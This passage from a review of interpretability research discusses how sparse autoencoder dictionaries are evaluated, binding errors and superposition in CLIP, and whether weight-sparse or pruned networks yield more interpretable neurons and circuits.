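By 2026, several studies had questioned both the measures and the dictionaries. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the units of autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 with human-written labels. They allowed several units to match one label, because autoencoders sometimes split a concept. For example, one unit might respond to stripes and another to bellies, with no single unit for "striped belly".

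A unit can match a label by chance, especially in a large dictionary, where even some randomly initialized units will match. The team therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder and added a second test. They made pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird whose belly is solid in one picture and striped in the other. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the units matched to "striped" should turn on and those matched to "solid" should turn off.

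Of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the paired pictures, and moderate sizes gave the best compromise. This is a problem for attempts to find all of a layer's features by enlarging the dictionary. Human labels are an imperfect standard, though, because a network may have useful features that nobody thought to label, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

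In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether different measures agree. They adapted a method used on language models, in which one AI model describes a unit and another uses the description to predict its activations. A captioning model first describes each patch of an image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the unit and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activation for each patch of five other images that strongly activate it and five random images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

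The team checked this score in a user study. Standard measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the monosemanticity score, did not correlate with it or with one another. So this score and the monosemanticity score differed on which units were interpretable, although each had passed a test with human participants. They may measure different things, since images can look alike without sharing a property that is easy to describe, and a description can fit images that look very different.

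Different training runs are also likely to produce different dictionaries, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello showed theoretically in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They proposed changes to the architecture and training that made the dictionaries more stable. If two runs on mixed4d gave different directions for cars, neither dictionary could be trusted as a list of the network's own features.

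According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), this instability may come from the features rather than from a failure of training. If a concept varies continuously, many sets of directions can cover it equally well, just as one can divide the range of curve orientations at different angles. This explains why two dictionaries might place the boundary between neighboring curve detectors at different orientations. It is less clear how it would explain why one dictionary separates cats from cars and another does not.

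### Shared neurons and binding errors

If neurons serve several features, the resulting interference might cause visible mistakes. In the ICCV workshop paper *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for such mistakes in a CLIP transformer. CLIP often fails to connect properties to the right objects, which researchers call the binding problem. When asked about "a green square" in a picture with a red square and a green circle, the model attended to both.

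The team made 500 pictures of simple objects in five shapes, six colors and five positions. They recorded 24,576 units across CLIP's layers and counted which properties appeared in the 30 pictures that most activated each one. One unit in the 16th layer responded to circles and squares, especially pink and red ones. For each pair of properties, they calculated a measure of superposition from the 1,000 most selective units. When a pair had a higher value, its two properties were closer together in CLIP's output and more often confused. The team called the correlation weak and said further work should look for a more direct causal link.

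A more basic problem is that the measure, as the paper defines it, reflects how common the two properties are among the top images and can't show whether they share units. For each unit, the team divided the counts by their total, so that the shares of all 16 properties add up to 1. They then added the shares of the two properties and summed over units. With two units, the result is 2 whether one responds only to red and the other only to squares, or both respond half to red and half to squares.

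Binding errors can also occur without any polysemantic neurons. If a network has one pure neuron each for red, green, square and circle, a red square next to a green circle activates all four, and so does a green square next to a red circle. Unless the network also records which color belongs to which position, it can't tell the two pictures apart. The errors are therefore weak evidence of superposition, and giving every property its own neuron might not fix them.

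### Training with sparse weights

The second remedy that Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 was to train networks without polysemantic neurons. The most thorough recent attempt used language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

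This should make a network less likely to spread a feature over many neurons. Spreading a feature over 16 neurons takes at least 16 weights to write it and 16 more for each later neuron that reads it from all of them. A feature with its own neuron can take as few as one weight to write and one more for each later neuron that reads it.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest part of each model that could still do the task, replacing everything else with its average activation. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse models as in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, had only 12 nodes and nine connections. Some of the nodes they checked had one meaning across all the training data, but others did not, so sparse weights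 reduced mixing but did not eliminate it.

At a fixed size, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, while wider models improved the tradeoff. This fits what the superposition hypothesis would predict, but it isn't a clean test, because removing weights also limits what a network can compute, however it stores its features. The team described sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also had preliminary success training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. This comes close to the 2020 idea of unfolding, since the sparse model would serve as a readable version of the original.

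In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies images, and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more separate groups, but single neurons and sparse autoencoder features distinguished between classes less well than in the original model. Retraining without removing any weights had a similar effect, so pruning wasn't the main cause.

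Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the model's decisions about a class. In the original model, these circuits contained 15% of about 74,000 nodes on average. After pruning, they were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in the main comparison. They contained roughly three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The 16-fold reduction in language models also counts connections, which is a reason for caution, although the circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand had few nodes as well as few connections.

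Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, while the network was still forming its features, whereas Zhang pruned a trained network that could already have mixed them. Pruning may come too late to prevent polysemantic neurons. A closer test of the 2020 proposal would be to train image classifiers of several widths with sparse weights from the beginning and check whether their neurons still combine things like cats and cars.
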